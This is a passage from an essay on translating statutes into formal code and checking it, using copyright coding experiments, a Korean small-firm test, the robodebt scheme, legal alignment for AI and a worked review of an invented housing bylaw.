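Other differences look just as harmless but matter. One section gives copyright owners a right over certain commercial rentals of a literary work "other than a computer program". The first coder wrote a single rule requiring that the work is not a computer program, while the second wrote a general rule and an exception for computer programs. Witt and colleagues regard both as technically sound, but in their logic a rule applies only when all its conditions have been established. If nobody has recorded whether a work is a computer program, the first version seems to give the owner no right, and the second gives her one. Each coder had therefore decided, without noticing, who must prove whether the work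 is a computer program, which a court would have to decide.

Coders can also agree on a mistake. To decide whether copying for research is fair, the Act requires considering five matters, including how much of the work was copied. In the rules that Witt and colleagues print, the second coder lists all five, but the other two leave out the amount copied. Those two may have put it in a separate rule, since it matters only when someone copies part of a work. If they forgot it, a majority vote among the three would have removed a factor that the Act names.

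### A lawyer's reading

Witt and colleagues use the phrase "coding validation" for checks on the form of the code, such as whether it follows the rules of the language. Their next step, which they call legal alignment, is closer to validation in the sense of showing that a formula captures its target notion. The coder reads the provision, then the rest of the Act, and looks for Parliament's purpose. If the meaning is still unclear, she turns to presumptions that courts use, such as the presumption that Acts do not apply to past events. She then goes back to the text, writes the code and tests it, ideally on decided cases.

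This step exposed differences that checking only the code's form would miss. The Act says that people "shall" have regard to the five matters, but only two coders wrote them as obligations, while the third wrote them as plain statements. One coder treated "research or study" as a single term, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately in 1990.

Legal reading also shows where a rule should stop. The Act says that the matters a court must consider when deciding whether somebody authorised an infringement "include" three that it names. A rule that checks only those three would be wrong, so the coder has to mark the list as open. She can also mark words with open texture, as the coders in the experiment did by putting an asterisk beside them to tell users that a person has to decide.

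Careful reading cannot remove what Witt and colleagues call factual indeterminacy. For example, a newspaper that reproduces a work in its news reporting must sufficiently acknowledge it, but whether a particular newspaper did so depends on facts that don't yet exist when the coder writes the rule. Australian courts cannot settle the question in advance, because the constitution lets them decide only actual disputes about somebody's rights or duties. The coder's reading is therefore a forecast of what a court would say if someone sued, and many provisions are never litigated.

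Careful reading can also reveal choices that nobody knew they were making. Catala is a programming language for encoding tax and benefits law. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) reports that a team using Catala found a rule missing from another program for French family benefits. When Denis Merigoux and colleagues encoded French housing benefits, they used legal analysis and interviews to find what they called "micro-choices" of interpretation.

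Such a choice can be as small as when to round. In an invented example, a regulation says that a tenant's benefit has two parts and is rounded to the nearest euro. For one tenant the parts are €100.40 and €50.40. She gets €150 if the program rounds each part before adding them, and €151 if it adds them first. The programmer has to pick an order and may not realise that the regulation left it open. Comparing the program with the official one would not reveal the problem if both used the same order.

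### Grading against one's own reading

Coders often test their own rules. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the coder compares the machine's decision on a scenario with the decision she would have made. This catches slips in the code but not misreadings of the law. If she has misread a clause that affects 10 of her 100 scenarios, she and her program will give the same wrong answer in all 10, and the program will score 100 when it should score 90.

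An independent record, such as an election result, avoids this problem because it contains real decisions or outcomes that people produced without reference to the formaliser's reading. Bae cites work on Italy's electoral law in which applying rival readings to the 2022 data gives different elected deputies, and one of the readings reproduces the official outcome.

Bae built a much larger test from the annual reports of Korean companies. Korean law gives small and medium-sized firms advantages in tax, finance and public procurement. Roughly, a firm qualifies if its average revenue over three years is below a ceiling for its industry, its assets are below 500 billion won, and it does not belong to a larger group. A firm that outgrows the ceilings keeps its status for three more years.

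Listed firms say in their annual reports whether they qualify. Bae, who has no legal training, wrote the legal test as a program and compared its answers with the firms' statements for 10,901 firm-years (one firm in one year) between 2015 and 2023. Firms said yes in 66 per cent of firm-years, so a program that always answered yes would match the firms' statements that often.

When Korea rewrote the test in 2015, it added a transitional provision. Firms that had been small under the old rules stayed small in law until 31 March 2018, whatever their revenue. For 2015 to 2017, Bae's program agreed with 83 to 86 per cent of the firms' statements without this provision and 89 to 90 per cent with it. Over all nine years, agreement rose only from 87.8 to 88.9 per cent, because the provision expired in 2018. The provision is in the addenda at the end of the decree, so a coder who worked from the main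 text would have missed it, and test cases she wrote from the same text would not have revealed the omission.

The full program matched the firms 89.1 per cent of the time. Bae classified a sample of 60 of the 1,183 remaining disagreements, linking about a third to the rule on larger groups, which the program leaves out, and about a quarter to grace periods that firms had used before the data begin. By Bae's classification, most of the sampled disagreements reflect gaps in the program's facts and coverage.

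When Bae had language models write the programs, the two ways of grading gave different results. Given the relevant provisions, Gemini 3.8 Flash produced programs that agreed with Bae's own program in 98.9 per cent of cases, but with the firms' statements in only 89.0 per cent. The lower figure may understate the programs' accuracy, since some of the firms were surely wrong.

The standard that programs are graded against also changes how much one method seems to improve on another. Gemini's programs scored higher when it worked from a selection of provisions that included the addenda than when it worked from a short fixed list. The gain was 2.1 points when graded against Bae's program and 0.6 points against the firms' statements. Bae points out that part of this drop is automatic, because a program that matches Bae's more closely also reproduces its mistakes. But the same would happen to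 any coder who graded programs against her own reading.

### One sentence with two readings

The transitional provision contains a sentence that lawyers could read in two ways. It says that a firm that keeps its old status under the provision "shall not" count as small under the grace period. On reading (a), this applies only while the transitional status lasts, so the firm can begin its three-year grace period afterwards. On reading (b), the firm never gets a grace period. For a firm whose revenue stays above the new ceilings, the readings give these results:

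| Annual report for | Reading (a) | Reading (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2017 | small, by the transitional provision | small, by the transitional provision |
| 2018 to 2020 | small, by the grace period | not small |
| 2021 onwards | not small | not small |

Bae found no court decision or official guidance on this question, and had written reading (b) into the program. The two readings differ in 189 of the firm-years with statements. The firms' statements fit (b) in 130 of these and (a) in 59.

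This is evidence for (b), but weaker than 189 independent statements would be, because the statements come from only 78 firms, many of which repeated the same one year after year. Of those firms, 51 mostly fit (b), 26 mostly fit (a) and one is tied. The program that first extracted the statements from the reports got about 2 per cent of them wrong. The lean towards (b) appeared only after Bae corrected these errors; before that, the split was close. Bae then checked all 189 by hand, and a second person who did not know Bae's answers agreed with nearly all of them.

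Bae gives two reasons for taking the firms' statements seriously. Firms lose benefits by saying that they are not small, so those that said so had probably thought about it. Nearly all the firms that fit (a) had repeated the sentence from their earlier reports word for word, which looks more like habit than a legal opinion. A practising lawyer Bae consulted also preferred (b). A court could still choose (a), in which case the statements would record a common mistake.

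A record is no longer an independent check once the coder adjusts her program to fit it. De Millo and colleagues raised the same objection to programs and specifications that engineers adjust to each other. Bae did this once, choosing the grace period's starting date after seeing that the firms' statements favoured one option in 280 of 370 firm-years. Bae then split the firms in half, chose the date using one half and tested it on the other. The chosen date agreed with 89.2 per cent of the statements in the second half, and the alternative with 86.8 per cent. This rules out a choice that suits only particular firms, but not a misunderstanding that all the firms share.

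### When the record is wrong

Some records are more reliable than others, as Bae's two smaller tests show. One uses a research calculator of American income tax. For a single person aged 66 with wages of $589,370 and interest of $3,630 in 2023, the official figures give a tax of $173,949.50. The calculator gives $176,593 because it applies the tax rates for 2022, so a correct program would lose marks on this case.

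The other uses German health insurers' decisions about which hospitals may perform operations that require a minimum number of cases a year. An insurer can refuse a hospital if it has justified and substantial doubts that the hospital will reach the minimum. Among hospitals below the threshold, the share that received permission rose from 34 to 64 per cent within four years. No formula that compares a number with a threshold could reproduce these decisions. The record is still useful because it shows where an encoding should leave the decision to a person.

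A more serious problem is that officials may record thousands of decisions that are all unlawful in the same way. This happened in Australia under the robodebt scheme, in which the government used an automated system to find welfare recipients it had supposedly overpaid. The system averaged a person's yearly income across fortnights, although the law bases entitlement on actual earnings in each fortnight.

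Suppose, with invented figures, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. A woman has no job for 13 fortnights and correctly claims A$500 in each. She then works for 13 fortnights at A$1,600 and claims nothing. Her income for the year is A$20,800, or an average of A$800 a fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to only A$200 a fortnight, so the system calculates that she owes 13 × A$300 = A$3,900, although she legally owes nothing.

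The arithmetic is correct, and a proof assistant could confirm that the program follows the formula. The mistake is treating one twenty-sixth of a year's income as what she earned in a given fortnight. The city clinic's form, which had no box for dust, had the same kind of flaw in how it recorded injury.

If a researcher in 2017 had graded two programs against the agency's own debt notices, one that averaged incomes and one that followed the law, the averaging program would have scored far better. The Korean firms' statements deserve more trust than those notices, partly because a firm that says it is no longer small gives up money, whereas the Australian government collected money through its error.

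The scheme ran until 2019. The government recovered A$1.76 billion through it before a court ruled it illegal, and a government inquiry found that it caused at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. In 2021 a judge who approved a first settlement blamed "flawed income averaging tools", The New Daily reported in *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021). The victims' lawyers appealed after the inquiry uncovered new evidence.

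On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement, and the government will pay A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Victims had already received about A$112 million in 2022. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which makes an average of A$3,800 each, and puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

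Witt and colleagues describe robodebt as a legal error that somebody inadvertently encoded, and argue that teams should compare their code with the law early and often. That might not have been enough, because a lawyer's review of a formula helps only if the people in charge want to know the answer. The topics listed at the head of Beach (2026), the judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, include the failure of ministers and officials to find out that the scheme was unlawful, and "knowledge of or reckless indifference to such unlawfulness".

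### Enacting the code

A legislature could avoid having to check a program against a statute by enacting the program itself as law. The Korean parliament, for example, could have enacted a program for deciding which firms are small. Carnap called this kind of replacement explication, and here the legislature would have the authority to make it.

The program would have settled which of the sentence's two readings applied, since it would have returned one answer for each firm. But a programmer would have chosen that answer, perhaps without realising there was a choice, and most of the members who voted for it could not have read the code. The same would be true of the order in which a French program rounds two amounts. A court could now correct such a slip by looking at the purpose of the law, but if the code itself were enacted, the slip would be part of the law.

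*Legislation as Code for New Zealand*, a 2021 report by Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes, objects to giving code this status. Burdon and colleagues note its position that every rule in natural language needs human interpretation. A program that encodes such a rule is one interpretation of it, and should stay subordinate to the legislation so that a citizen who disagrees with the program can still argue from the text in court. Robodebt is a strong argument for this view, since its victims could win only because the system's calculations were not themselves the law.

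A supporter of enacted code could reply that it would have prevented robodebt. If Parliament had enacted a program that used each fortnight's income, the agency could not have run a different one and called it the law. This argument is fair for rules that consist of arithmetic but much weaker for copyright, where the user would have to tell the program whether a newspaper had given "sufficient acknowledgement". In answering, the user would be interpreting the law, and a court would have to review that answer even if nobody could question the code.

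In Australia, courts would still interpret a statute enacted as code, because the constitution gives them the exclusive power to say conclusively what a statute means. Judges would have to interpret a program written in a language that few of them know.

Drafters could also write the text and the code together, with only the text having legal force. When a programmer asks whether "unless" works in both directions, or when to round, the drafters can then settle the question and write the answer into the text before the law passes. This keeps most of the benefit of enacting the code, but it doesn't help with the many statutes that already exist.

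### Law as a target for AI

Most AI companies write their own rules for how their systems should behave. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, propose that designers also use the law. By "legal alignment" they mean making AI systems act in accordance with law, whereas Witt and colleagues use the phrase for making code match a statute. Under one version of the proposal, an AI system would follow the rules that would apply to a person in its place. For example, it would not make fraudulent claims when marketing a product, even if fraud law does not apply to AI systems.

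Kolt and colleagues mainly argue that law has more legitimacy than a company's rulebook because, in a democracy, laws ideally come from public institutions that people can hold to account. People who disagree about ethics can accept a law they dislike because they accept how it was made. Law also has established methods for dealing with new cases, and Kolt and colleagues suggest adapting these for situations where the rules give no clear answer.

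Designers would have to decide which country's law counts when, for example, the company is in California, the server in Ireland, the user in Brazil and the injured person in Kenya. Legal concepts such as intent are also hard to apply to AI systems. Kolt and colleagues list a formal guarantee of compliance as one option, but that requires someone to define "lawful" formally.

The Korean test suggests how hard that would be. The answer to Bae's yes-or-no question depended mostly on revenue and dates, yet the program disagreed with the firms in one case out of nine. Copyright and negligence are much harder. A one-sided predicate that covers only clearly lawful actions, like the one for FERPA, is more realistic.

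Even a perfect formal definition of "lawful" would not capture what is right. In much of the English-speaking world, a stranger who could easily save a child drowning in a shallow pond breaks no law by just watching. An AI sales agent could legally talk a lonely pensioner into a subscription he doesn't need, as long as it told him the price and the terms. Kolt and colleagues accept this, and call the law a critical "lower bound" that other approaches to alignment should build on.

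If the law is a lower bound, every right act must be lawful, which is also false. Americans who hid escaped slaves in the 1850s broke federal law, and an AI system that always obeyed the law would have refused to help them. Kolt and colleagues base their case on law made by legitimate institutions in democratic societies. That excludes a dictator's decrees, but it does not obviously exclude an act of the American Congress. Their proposal is easier to defend as a strong default than as a strict requirement, since cases like this are rare and people would have good reason to worry about an AI system that decided for itself which laws to break.

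Officials can also be wrong about what the law is. An AI system working for the Australian welfare agency in 2017 would have sent out the same false debts if it had accepted the agency's reading of the law. If it had read the statute itself and refused, it would have been right, but it would also have overruled a government department on a point of law that no court had yet decided. Designers who want AI systems to follow the law have to decide whose reading the systems should follow until a court rules.

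## How people can review a formal predicate

No single check on an encoded statute catches every mistake, so reviewers need to combine several. The order matters, because people who know a formula's verdict on a case may judge the case differently. One workable order is:

1. State the target notion, its source and who settles disputes about it.
2. List every undefined term with its plain meaning.
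3. Check that the formula can be both true and false.
4. Ask somebody who has not seen the original to put the formula back into ordinary language.
5. Ask other people to judge borderline cases before they see the formula's verdicts.
6. Commission a second formula and search for cases where the two differ.
7. Alter the formula and see whether the test cases expose the change.
8. Compare the formula's verdicts with independent records.
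9. State the scope, the assumptions and a date for the next review.

Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, mostly on small samples. An invented rule shows what each step can find. Suppose a county has this bylaw about emergency housing:

*The county may refuse emergency housing to an applicant who, in the year before applying, turned down suitable accommodation without good reason, unless a child lives with the applicant.*

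Its programmer writes this predicate:

*MayRefuse(a) holds if a turned down every suitable place that the county offered in the past year, a's file contains no good reason for this, and no child lives with a.*

### The rule and its terms

The reviewers first write down that MayRefuse should capture the county's legal power to refuse under this bylaw. The housing tribunal settles disputes about the bylaw, and the county's lawyer decides until the tribunal has ruled. Without this note, a reviewer might call the formula wrong because it is cruel to turn anyone away in January. That may be a good objection to the bylaw, but if the bylaw is cruel, a correct formula will give cruel results too.

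Writing the note exposes a fault in the county's plan to let its program reject everyone for whom MayRefuse holds. The bylaw only permits refusal, and officers often find a bed anyway. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, in *An Interdisciplinary Methodology to Validate Formal Representations of Legal Text*, list five questions for lawyers who review a formula. One is whether the formula matches the article in expressing an obligation, a permission or a definition. The others are whether it captures the concepts the article states, whether it captures those the article implies, what is missing and what is wrong.

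Next, the programmer lists what each undefined term means in practice.

| Term | Meaning that the programmer gave it |
|---|---|
| turned down | The housing system lists the offer as closed and not accepted |
| suitable | The place has enough bedrooms for the household |
| good reason | An officer has marked a reason on the file as good |
| child lives with | The population register lists somebody under 18 at the applicant's address |

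A reviewer objects to the last row because most people who apply for emergency housing have no address, so the exception for children would protect almost nobody. The programmer changes the meaning to "somebody under 18 slept in the same place as the applicant on the night before the application". The reviewers accept the other three rows, and all three later turn out to be wrong.

Lukas Westhofen and colleagues met a similar difficulty when they formalised part of the German road traffic act for self-driving cars. They call it the congruence problem: whether a rule means the same in the system as it does in law. Their paper is in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022).

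### A true case and a false case

A model finder can search for an applicant for whom MayRefuse is true and one for whom it is false. It finds both immediately, but a hasty reviewer would miss that the applicant for whom the formula is true has never received an offer. He meets the condition of having turned down every suitable place the county offered him only because it offered him none. Under this formula, the county could refuse nearly every first-time applicant who has no child. To fix this, the programmer replaces "every suitable place" with "a suitable place".

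For each condition, the reviewers also use the model finder to look for two applicants who differ only in that condition and get different verdicts. If no such pair exists, the condition has no effect on the verdict. Here every condition has such a pair.

### Reading the formula back

In the county's code, the condition about the past year is today − *t* ≤ 365, where *t* is the day the applicant turned a place down. The reviewers replace names such as MayRefuse with letters, then give the code and the list of meanings to a woman from the parks department who has never read the bylaw. She writes that a person meets the definition if "in the 365 days up to today" they turned down a place with enough bedrooms, and so on.

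The lawyer compares this with the bylaw and sees that the year ends on the day of the decision instead of the day of the application. Suppose two women apply on 1 March and the county decides on 20 March. One of them turned down a room on 10 March, after applying. The formula counts this against her, but the bylaw doesn't. The other turned down a room on 10 March of the previous year, which the bylaw counts and the formula misses. The translator should not see the bylaw, because someone who had read it would probably have taken the 365 days to mean the year before applying.

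A tool called claimcheck automates this kind of back-translation for Dafny, a programming language whose tools can prove that code meets its specification. One language model translates a formal statement into English without seeing the requirement, and another compares the translation with the requirement. In *New open tool*, fernanda, one of the people behind claimcheck, uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a proof guarantees and what people wanted it to guarantee.

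The tool's makers tested it on 36 pairs of requirements and formal statements, after deliberately spoiling eight of the statements, for example by making them trivially true. According to their documentation in Socket's software listing *claimcheck*, the tool judged 104 of 108 pairs correctly over three runs. A single model that did both jobs in one request got 31 of 36 right, and a general coding assistant that saw everything at once got 25. Approving every pair would have got 28 right.

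Blind translation may explain the difference, as the makers claim, but the versions also used different models and grouped their requests differently. The four errors would also matter more if they all concerned spoiled statements, since only 24 of the 108 statements were spoiled. Names can also reveal the requirement to the translator. In one example from the documentation, the requirement is that a counter is never negative, and the formal statement is named CounterNonNegative.

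Lawyers need such a translation because few of them can read the formulas. Bartolini and colleagues worked with formulas for the GDPR that even computer experts could follow only after repeated explanations. For two provisions, they prepared the commented code, an automatic translation into stilted English, and a version broken down by hand into premise, conclusion, concepts and overall meaning. Four legal evaluators, two of whom knew some deontic logic, answered questions such as whether they could identify the premise and whether they understood the formula.

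The two evaluators without a background in logic answered no to every question about the code. Across all four evaluators, about 41 per cent of answers were yes for the automatic translation and about 98 per cent for the handmade version. These figures measure only whether the lawyers thought they understood the formula. The handmade version of Article 7(1) also gives the premise and the conclusion in the exact words of the GDPR, so a lawyer could have answered several of the questions from the article alone.

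A more literal line in the same handmade version shows what back-translation can find. Article 7(1) requires a controller who relies on consent to be able to prove it. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is someone else who handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the literal line, the duty arises only if the controller has nominated a processor. A dentist who handles her patients' data herself has no processor, so unless another formula covers her, she would not have to prove consent. Bartolini and colleagues left legal correctness to later work.

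### Judging cases before seeing the verdicts

The county's lawyer now describes 30 borderline cases. Six people who haven't seen the formula judge them: two housing officers, a second lawyer, a social worker and two people who have been homeless. For each case, a panelist can answer that the county is allowed to refuse, that it isn't, or that the description doesn't settle the matter.

All six give the same definite answer in 21 cases, and MayRefuse disagrees with the panel in two of them. Both concern fathers whose children spend half the week with each parent. One father lost his flat on a Monday, when his daughters were at their mother's, so nobody under 18 had slept where he had. The panel thinks his daughters obviously live with him. The programmer changes the formula so that an officer decides whenever a child has two homes.

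In four cases, most of the judges say they can't decide from the description. They would accept the reason of a man who turned down a room "because of his back", for instance, if the room was on the third floor and the building had no lift. His case needs more facts, and the formula can stay as it is. In the remaining five cases, the judges know the facts and still disagree. For example, they split over a woman who turned down a hostel because it didn't take her dog. Her case shows that "good reason" has open texture, so an officer or the tribunal has to decide her case.

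Reviewers need the third answer because people, and language models even more, tend to fill in missing facts. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, studied translations of mathematics into Lean, whose meaning often depends on definitions elsewhere in a textbook. They gave models 85 translations without the context needed to judge them. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, recognised only 28 per cent of them as undecidable. For 52 of the 85, it judged both possible readings correctly in all three attempts when the context spelled them out, but gave a definite verdict every time without that context.

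Feng and colleagues also measured agreement between their human experts. One expert marked which parts of a text and its translation corresponded and whether they matched, and another reviewed and corrected the markings. By the paper's measure, the original and corrected markings overlapped by 81.9 per cent. Because the second expert had seen the first one's work, this figure measures how much a reviewer changed, not how often two people reach the same judgement independently.

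The procedure in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) comes closer to what the county needs. Its annotators see the outputs in random order, without being told which method produced each one or what the automatic judges decided. They judge whether a formalisation states what its source says, even if the source's reasoning is bad. The paper also uses a language model as a judge, and acknowledges that its authors chose the model's final instructions after measuring how well it agreed with people, so they could have chosen instructions that happened to suit those examples.

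The county has the same problem once the programmer has changed MayRefuse to fit the panel's answers. The 30 cases can no longer show that the predicate is right. The lawyer therefore writes ten more for the panel to judge, and the programmer doesn't see them until the end.

### A second formula

A second programmer now encodes the bylaw without seeing the first one's work:

*MayTurnAway(a) holds if a turned down a suitable place in the year before applying, an officer marked a's reason as bad, and no child lives with a.*

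The difference is in how the two predicates treat reasons. MayRefuse needs the absence of a good mark on the file, and MayTurnAway needs the presence of a bad one. Four yes-or-no facts matter: whether the applicant turned down a suitable place, whether the file has a good mark, whether it has a bad mark, and whether a child lives with the applicant. A solver can try all 16 combinations. The predicates differ in two of them, both for applicants without children who turned down a suitable place:

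| Good mark on file | Bad mark on file | MayRefuse | MayTurnAway |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | holds | fails |
| no | yes | holds | holds |
| yes | no | fails | fails |
| yes | yes | fails | holds |

The top row describes someone whom no officer asked for a reason. The bottom row describes someone whose reason one officer accepted and another rejected. The lawyer thinks the county may refuse a person only if it can show that their reason was bad, so it may refuse neither of them. Each programmer got one of these cases wrong. The corrected formula requires a bad mark and no good mark for a refusal.

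Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, did this on a larger scale. They had nine language models turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions. One of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, also matched conditions that had the same meaning in different trees. A solver then searched each pair of trees for combinations of facts on which they gave different results, and Claude turned a selection of these combinations into short stories that a lawyer could judge.

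Of the 304 pairs of trees that had enough in common to compare, about half always gave the same result. How much two trees had in common had almost no relation to how many cases they disagreed on, so reading them side by side would not have shown how often they disagreed. Pairs with very little in common almost always came out equivalent, because the solver could compare only the few conditions they shared. A reviewer told that two formulas agree should therefore ask how much of each the solver compared.

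One story was about a company that sells police forces a system for inferring people's race from their faces. The EU's AI Act bans such systems but has an exception that mentions lawfully acquired data and law enforcement. Four of the trees prohibited the system and four allowed it, because the models interpreted the exception differently. The ninth tree did not branch on this point. Legal commentators also disagree about the clause, so the difference the solver found reflects a real ambiguity in the law.

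Another disagreement came from a mistake. An EU directive protects consumers from unfair contract terms that they had no chance to negotiate, and the supplier has to prove that a term was negotiated. Kimi K2.5 required two conditions for a term to count as not negotiated, although either is enough. Vernie and Grabmair also noticed that Kimi and another model, GLM-5.1, both treated the directive's rule about terms drafted in advance as the whole definition, although it covers only one kind of non-negotiated term. Comparing the two models' trees can't reveal this error because both contain it.

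The stories need checking as well, since a language model wrote them and Vernie and Grabmair did not test whether each one matched the solver's result. They also gave the models only the text of each provision, without the guidance and court decisions that a lawyer would consult.

### Altering the formula

The reviewers next check whether their cases would reveal a mistake. The programmer makes 12 altered versions of MayRefuse, each with one condition dropped or changed, and the panel's cases expose 11 of them. They miss the version without the word "suitable" because the lawyer had been thinking about people's reasons, and every place in the 30 stories was suitable.

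She adds a case in which a wheelchair user turned down a fourth-floor flat in a building with no lift. He gave no explanation, and an officer marked his reason as bad. The panel agrees that the county may not refuse him. The altered formula gets this wrong, as intended, but so does the real one, because it counts a flat with enough bedrooms as "suitable". The reviewers had accepted that definition when they read the list of terms. The programmer changes the definition so that an officer has to check the home against the applicant's needs.

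*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) tests a specification by altering the outputs in test cases while leaving the specification unchanged. A good specification accepts a program's correct output and rejects wrong ones. Lahiri's tool changes the correct output of each test in up to five ways and calculates the share of these wrong outputs that the specification rejects.

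In one problem, a program has to find the elements that two lists have in common. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the answer is 4 and 5. GPT-4 wrote a specification that requires every returned element to be in both lists and none to appear twice. Human reviewers labelled it strong, but it also accepts 4 alone, and even an empty answer, because it doesn't require the program to return all the common elements. The tool gave the specification a score of 0.6.

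Lahiri found at least two more specifications that people had labelled strong but that were too weak. The tool could handle only 64 of the 153 specifications at the time, and its scores mostly agreed with the human labels. It also exposed mistakes in the test cases, including one that gave 25 as the cube of 5, so reviewers should also check the test when a formula fails it.

### Records, scope and renewal

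The housing tribunal decided 60 appeals last year without using MayRefuse. The reviewers apply MayRefuse to the facts on file and get the tribunal's result in 50. In eight of the other ten, the county had posted an offer to an address the applicant had already left. The housing system closes an offer after five days without a reply, and the formula counts every closed offer as turned down.

The panel could not have found this, because each of its stories stated that somebody had turned a place down. Bae's comparison with company statements similarly exposed a missing provision. The reviewers list the last two differences as still unexplained.

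The county's own refusals would have been a poor record to use, because the same system that closes the offers produces them. As with the robodebt notices, a formula could match the refusals perfectly by repeating their error. Even the tribunal's record is incomplete, since it covers only people who appealed, and someone with nowhere to receive post may never learn that she can appeal.

After these corrections the predicate reads:

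*MayRefuse(a) holds if, in the year before applying, a received and turned down a place that an officer had found suitable for a, an officer marked a's reason as bad and none marked it as good, and no child lives with a.*

The reviewers then write down the predicate's limits. It covers only adults, because another law protects homeless teenagers, and it assumes that officers record reasons accurately. The county uses it only as a necessary condition for refusing somebody, so the program blocks the refusal if the predicate fails, and an officer decides if it holds. The reviewers will repeat the review in two years, or sooner if the bylaw or the housing system changes or the tribunal rules on one of the terms.

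### What each kind of validity asks

Social scientists have long had to check whether their measurements capture the ideas they are meant to. They call something they cannot measure directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness, a construct, and they infer it from things they can measure, such as pupils' test scores. Construct validity is the extent to which the measurement captures the construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, applies this idea to computer systems. It distinguishes several kinds of validity, and each gives reviewers a different question to ask about a predicate.

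| Kind | Question about a predicate | Example for MayRefuse |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do its verdicts look plausible? | Officers read 20 verdicts and find none absurd |
| Content validity | Do people agree on what the notion includes, and does the predicate cover all of that and nothing else? | The lawyer compares the back-translation with the bylaw |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other accepted measures of the same notion? | The reviewers compare it with the tribunal's decisions |
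| Discriminant validity | Does it partly track something else? | It may hold more often for people who speak little English and can't explain their reasons |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it doesn't use? | People for whom it holds should lose more of their appeals |
| Hypothesis validity | Do its results fit what people already have good reason to believe? | If the county offers better places, it should hold less often |
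| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Officers who need free beds may start to mark more reasons as bad |

The nine steps produce a lot of evidence about content and convergent validity but little about discriminant or consequential validity. The county could test for the language problem by comparing how often the formula holds among applicants who needed an interpreter and those who didn't. It can learn how officers respond only after it starts using the formula, which is another reason to set a renewal date.

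Jacobs and Wallach also discuss reliability, which means getting similar results when somebody repeats the measurement. A formula always gives the same verdict on the same file, but two officers may mark the same reason differently. The county could ask two officers to mark 50 reasons separately. If they disagree on 15, many applicants' verdicts would depend on which officer marked their reason, even with a perfect formula.

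### How reviewers go wrong

Both of the county's programmers treated a closed offer as a refused one, so comparing their formulas could not reveal the mistake. A second programmer from a tenants' charity might have known the difference. Using several language models gives less protection than one might expect, because they have probably learned from many of the same texts.

Reviewers may also be less careful when they hear that a proof assistant has checked the proof. Isabelle accepted Singh's vacuous lemmas about jokes and the murderer at the door. The county can ask people to review the definitions before telling them that a proof exists.

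The people running a review can also plant faults, as claimcheck's makers did, and use them to estimate how many real faults remain. Suppose the programmer hides five faults in the formula and its list of terms, and the reviewers find four of them along with eight real ones. If they find real faults as easily as planted ones, they have found about 80 per cent of the real ones, so there were about ten in total and about two remain. This estimate is too low if the remaining faults are misreadings that everybody shares.

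Reviewers should list every fault, not just pass or fail the formula. In tests by Feng and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra was about 93 per cent accurate at telling faithful translations from unfaithful ones, but it found every defect in only 4.5 per cent of the translations that had two or more. If a reviewer lists only one of several faults, the formula will still be faulty after a programmer fixes that one. Human experts also miss faults. Feng and colleagues describe a theorem about both real and complex numbers whose Lean version, in a benchmark compiled by experts, covered only the complex ones. Other experts corrected it later.

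The choice of panel can also hide disagreement. Suppose the county had asked only its own officers and lawyers, and they had agreed on 27 of the 30 cases. Adding two people who have been homeless lowers that number to 21. The lower number is more useful, because the panel agreed on the other six cases only when it included nobody who had been homeless. Two people can't speak for everybody who has slept in a car, but their answers can show the county which cases to ask more people about.

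A language model that reviews a formula may repeat the reading of the formula's author, especially if the same model wrote it. It can infer the intended meaning from the names or comments and report that meaning even if the formula expresses something else. Removing the names and comments helps. It also helps to ask the model for two readings of each term and a case where they give different results, because Feng and colleagues found that a model could judge readings it had failed to think of.

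### What a review report may claim

A report can describe what the reviewers did and found, for example "the judges agreed on seven of the ten cases that the programmer had not seen, and MayRefuse gave the same answer in all seven". It should name the judges and the versions of the formula and the bylaw. It should also say that the programmer changed the formula after seeing the tribunal's 60 appeals, so only later appeals can test the revised formula.

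The report should not claim that MayRefuse is correct, and seven matches are weak evidence even for a low error rate. A formula that is wrong in 35 per cent of such cases would still match seven in a row about one time in twenty, because 0.65^7 is about 0.05. If the reviewers check 300 real applications, drawn at random, and find no mistake, they can say that the error rate is probably below 1 per cent. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 300 correct verdicts is 0.99^300, which is also about 0.05. This estimate holds only for applications like those in the sample, and only if the reviewers don't share the formula's mistakes.

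The county should publish the five cases the panel disagreed on, with each judge's answer. If an officer later refuses a woman because she would not leave her dog, she can show the tribunal that some of the county's own judges thought her reason was good.
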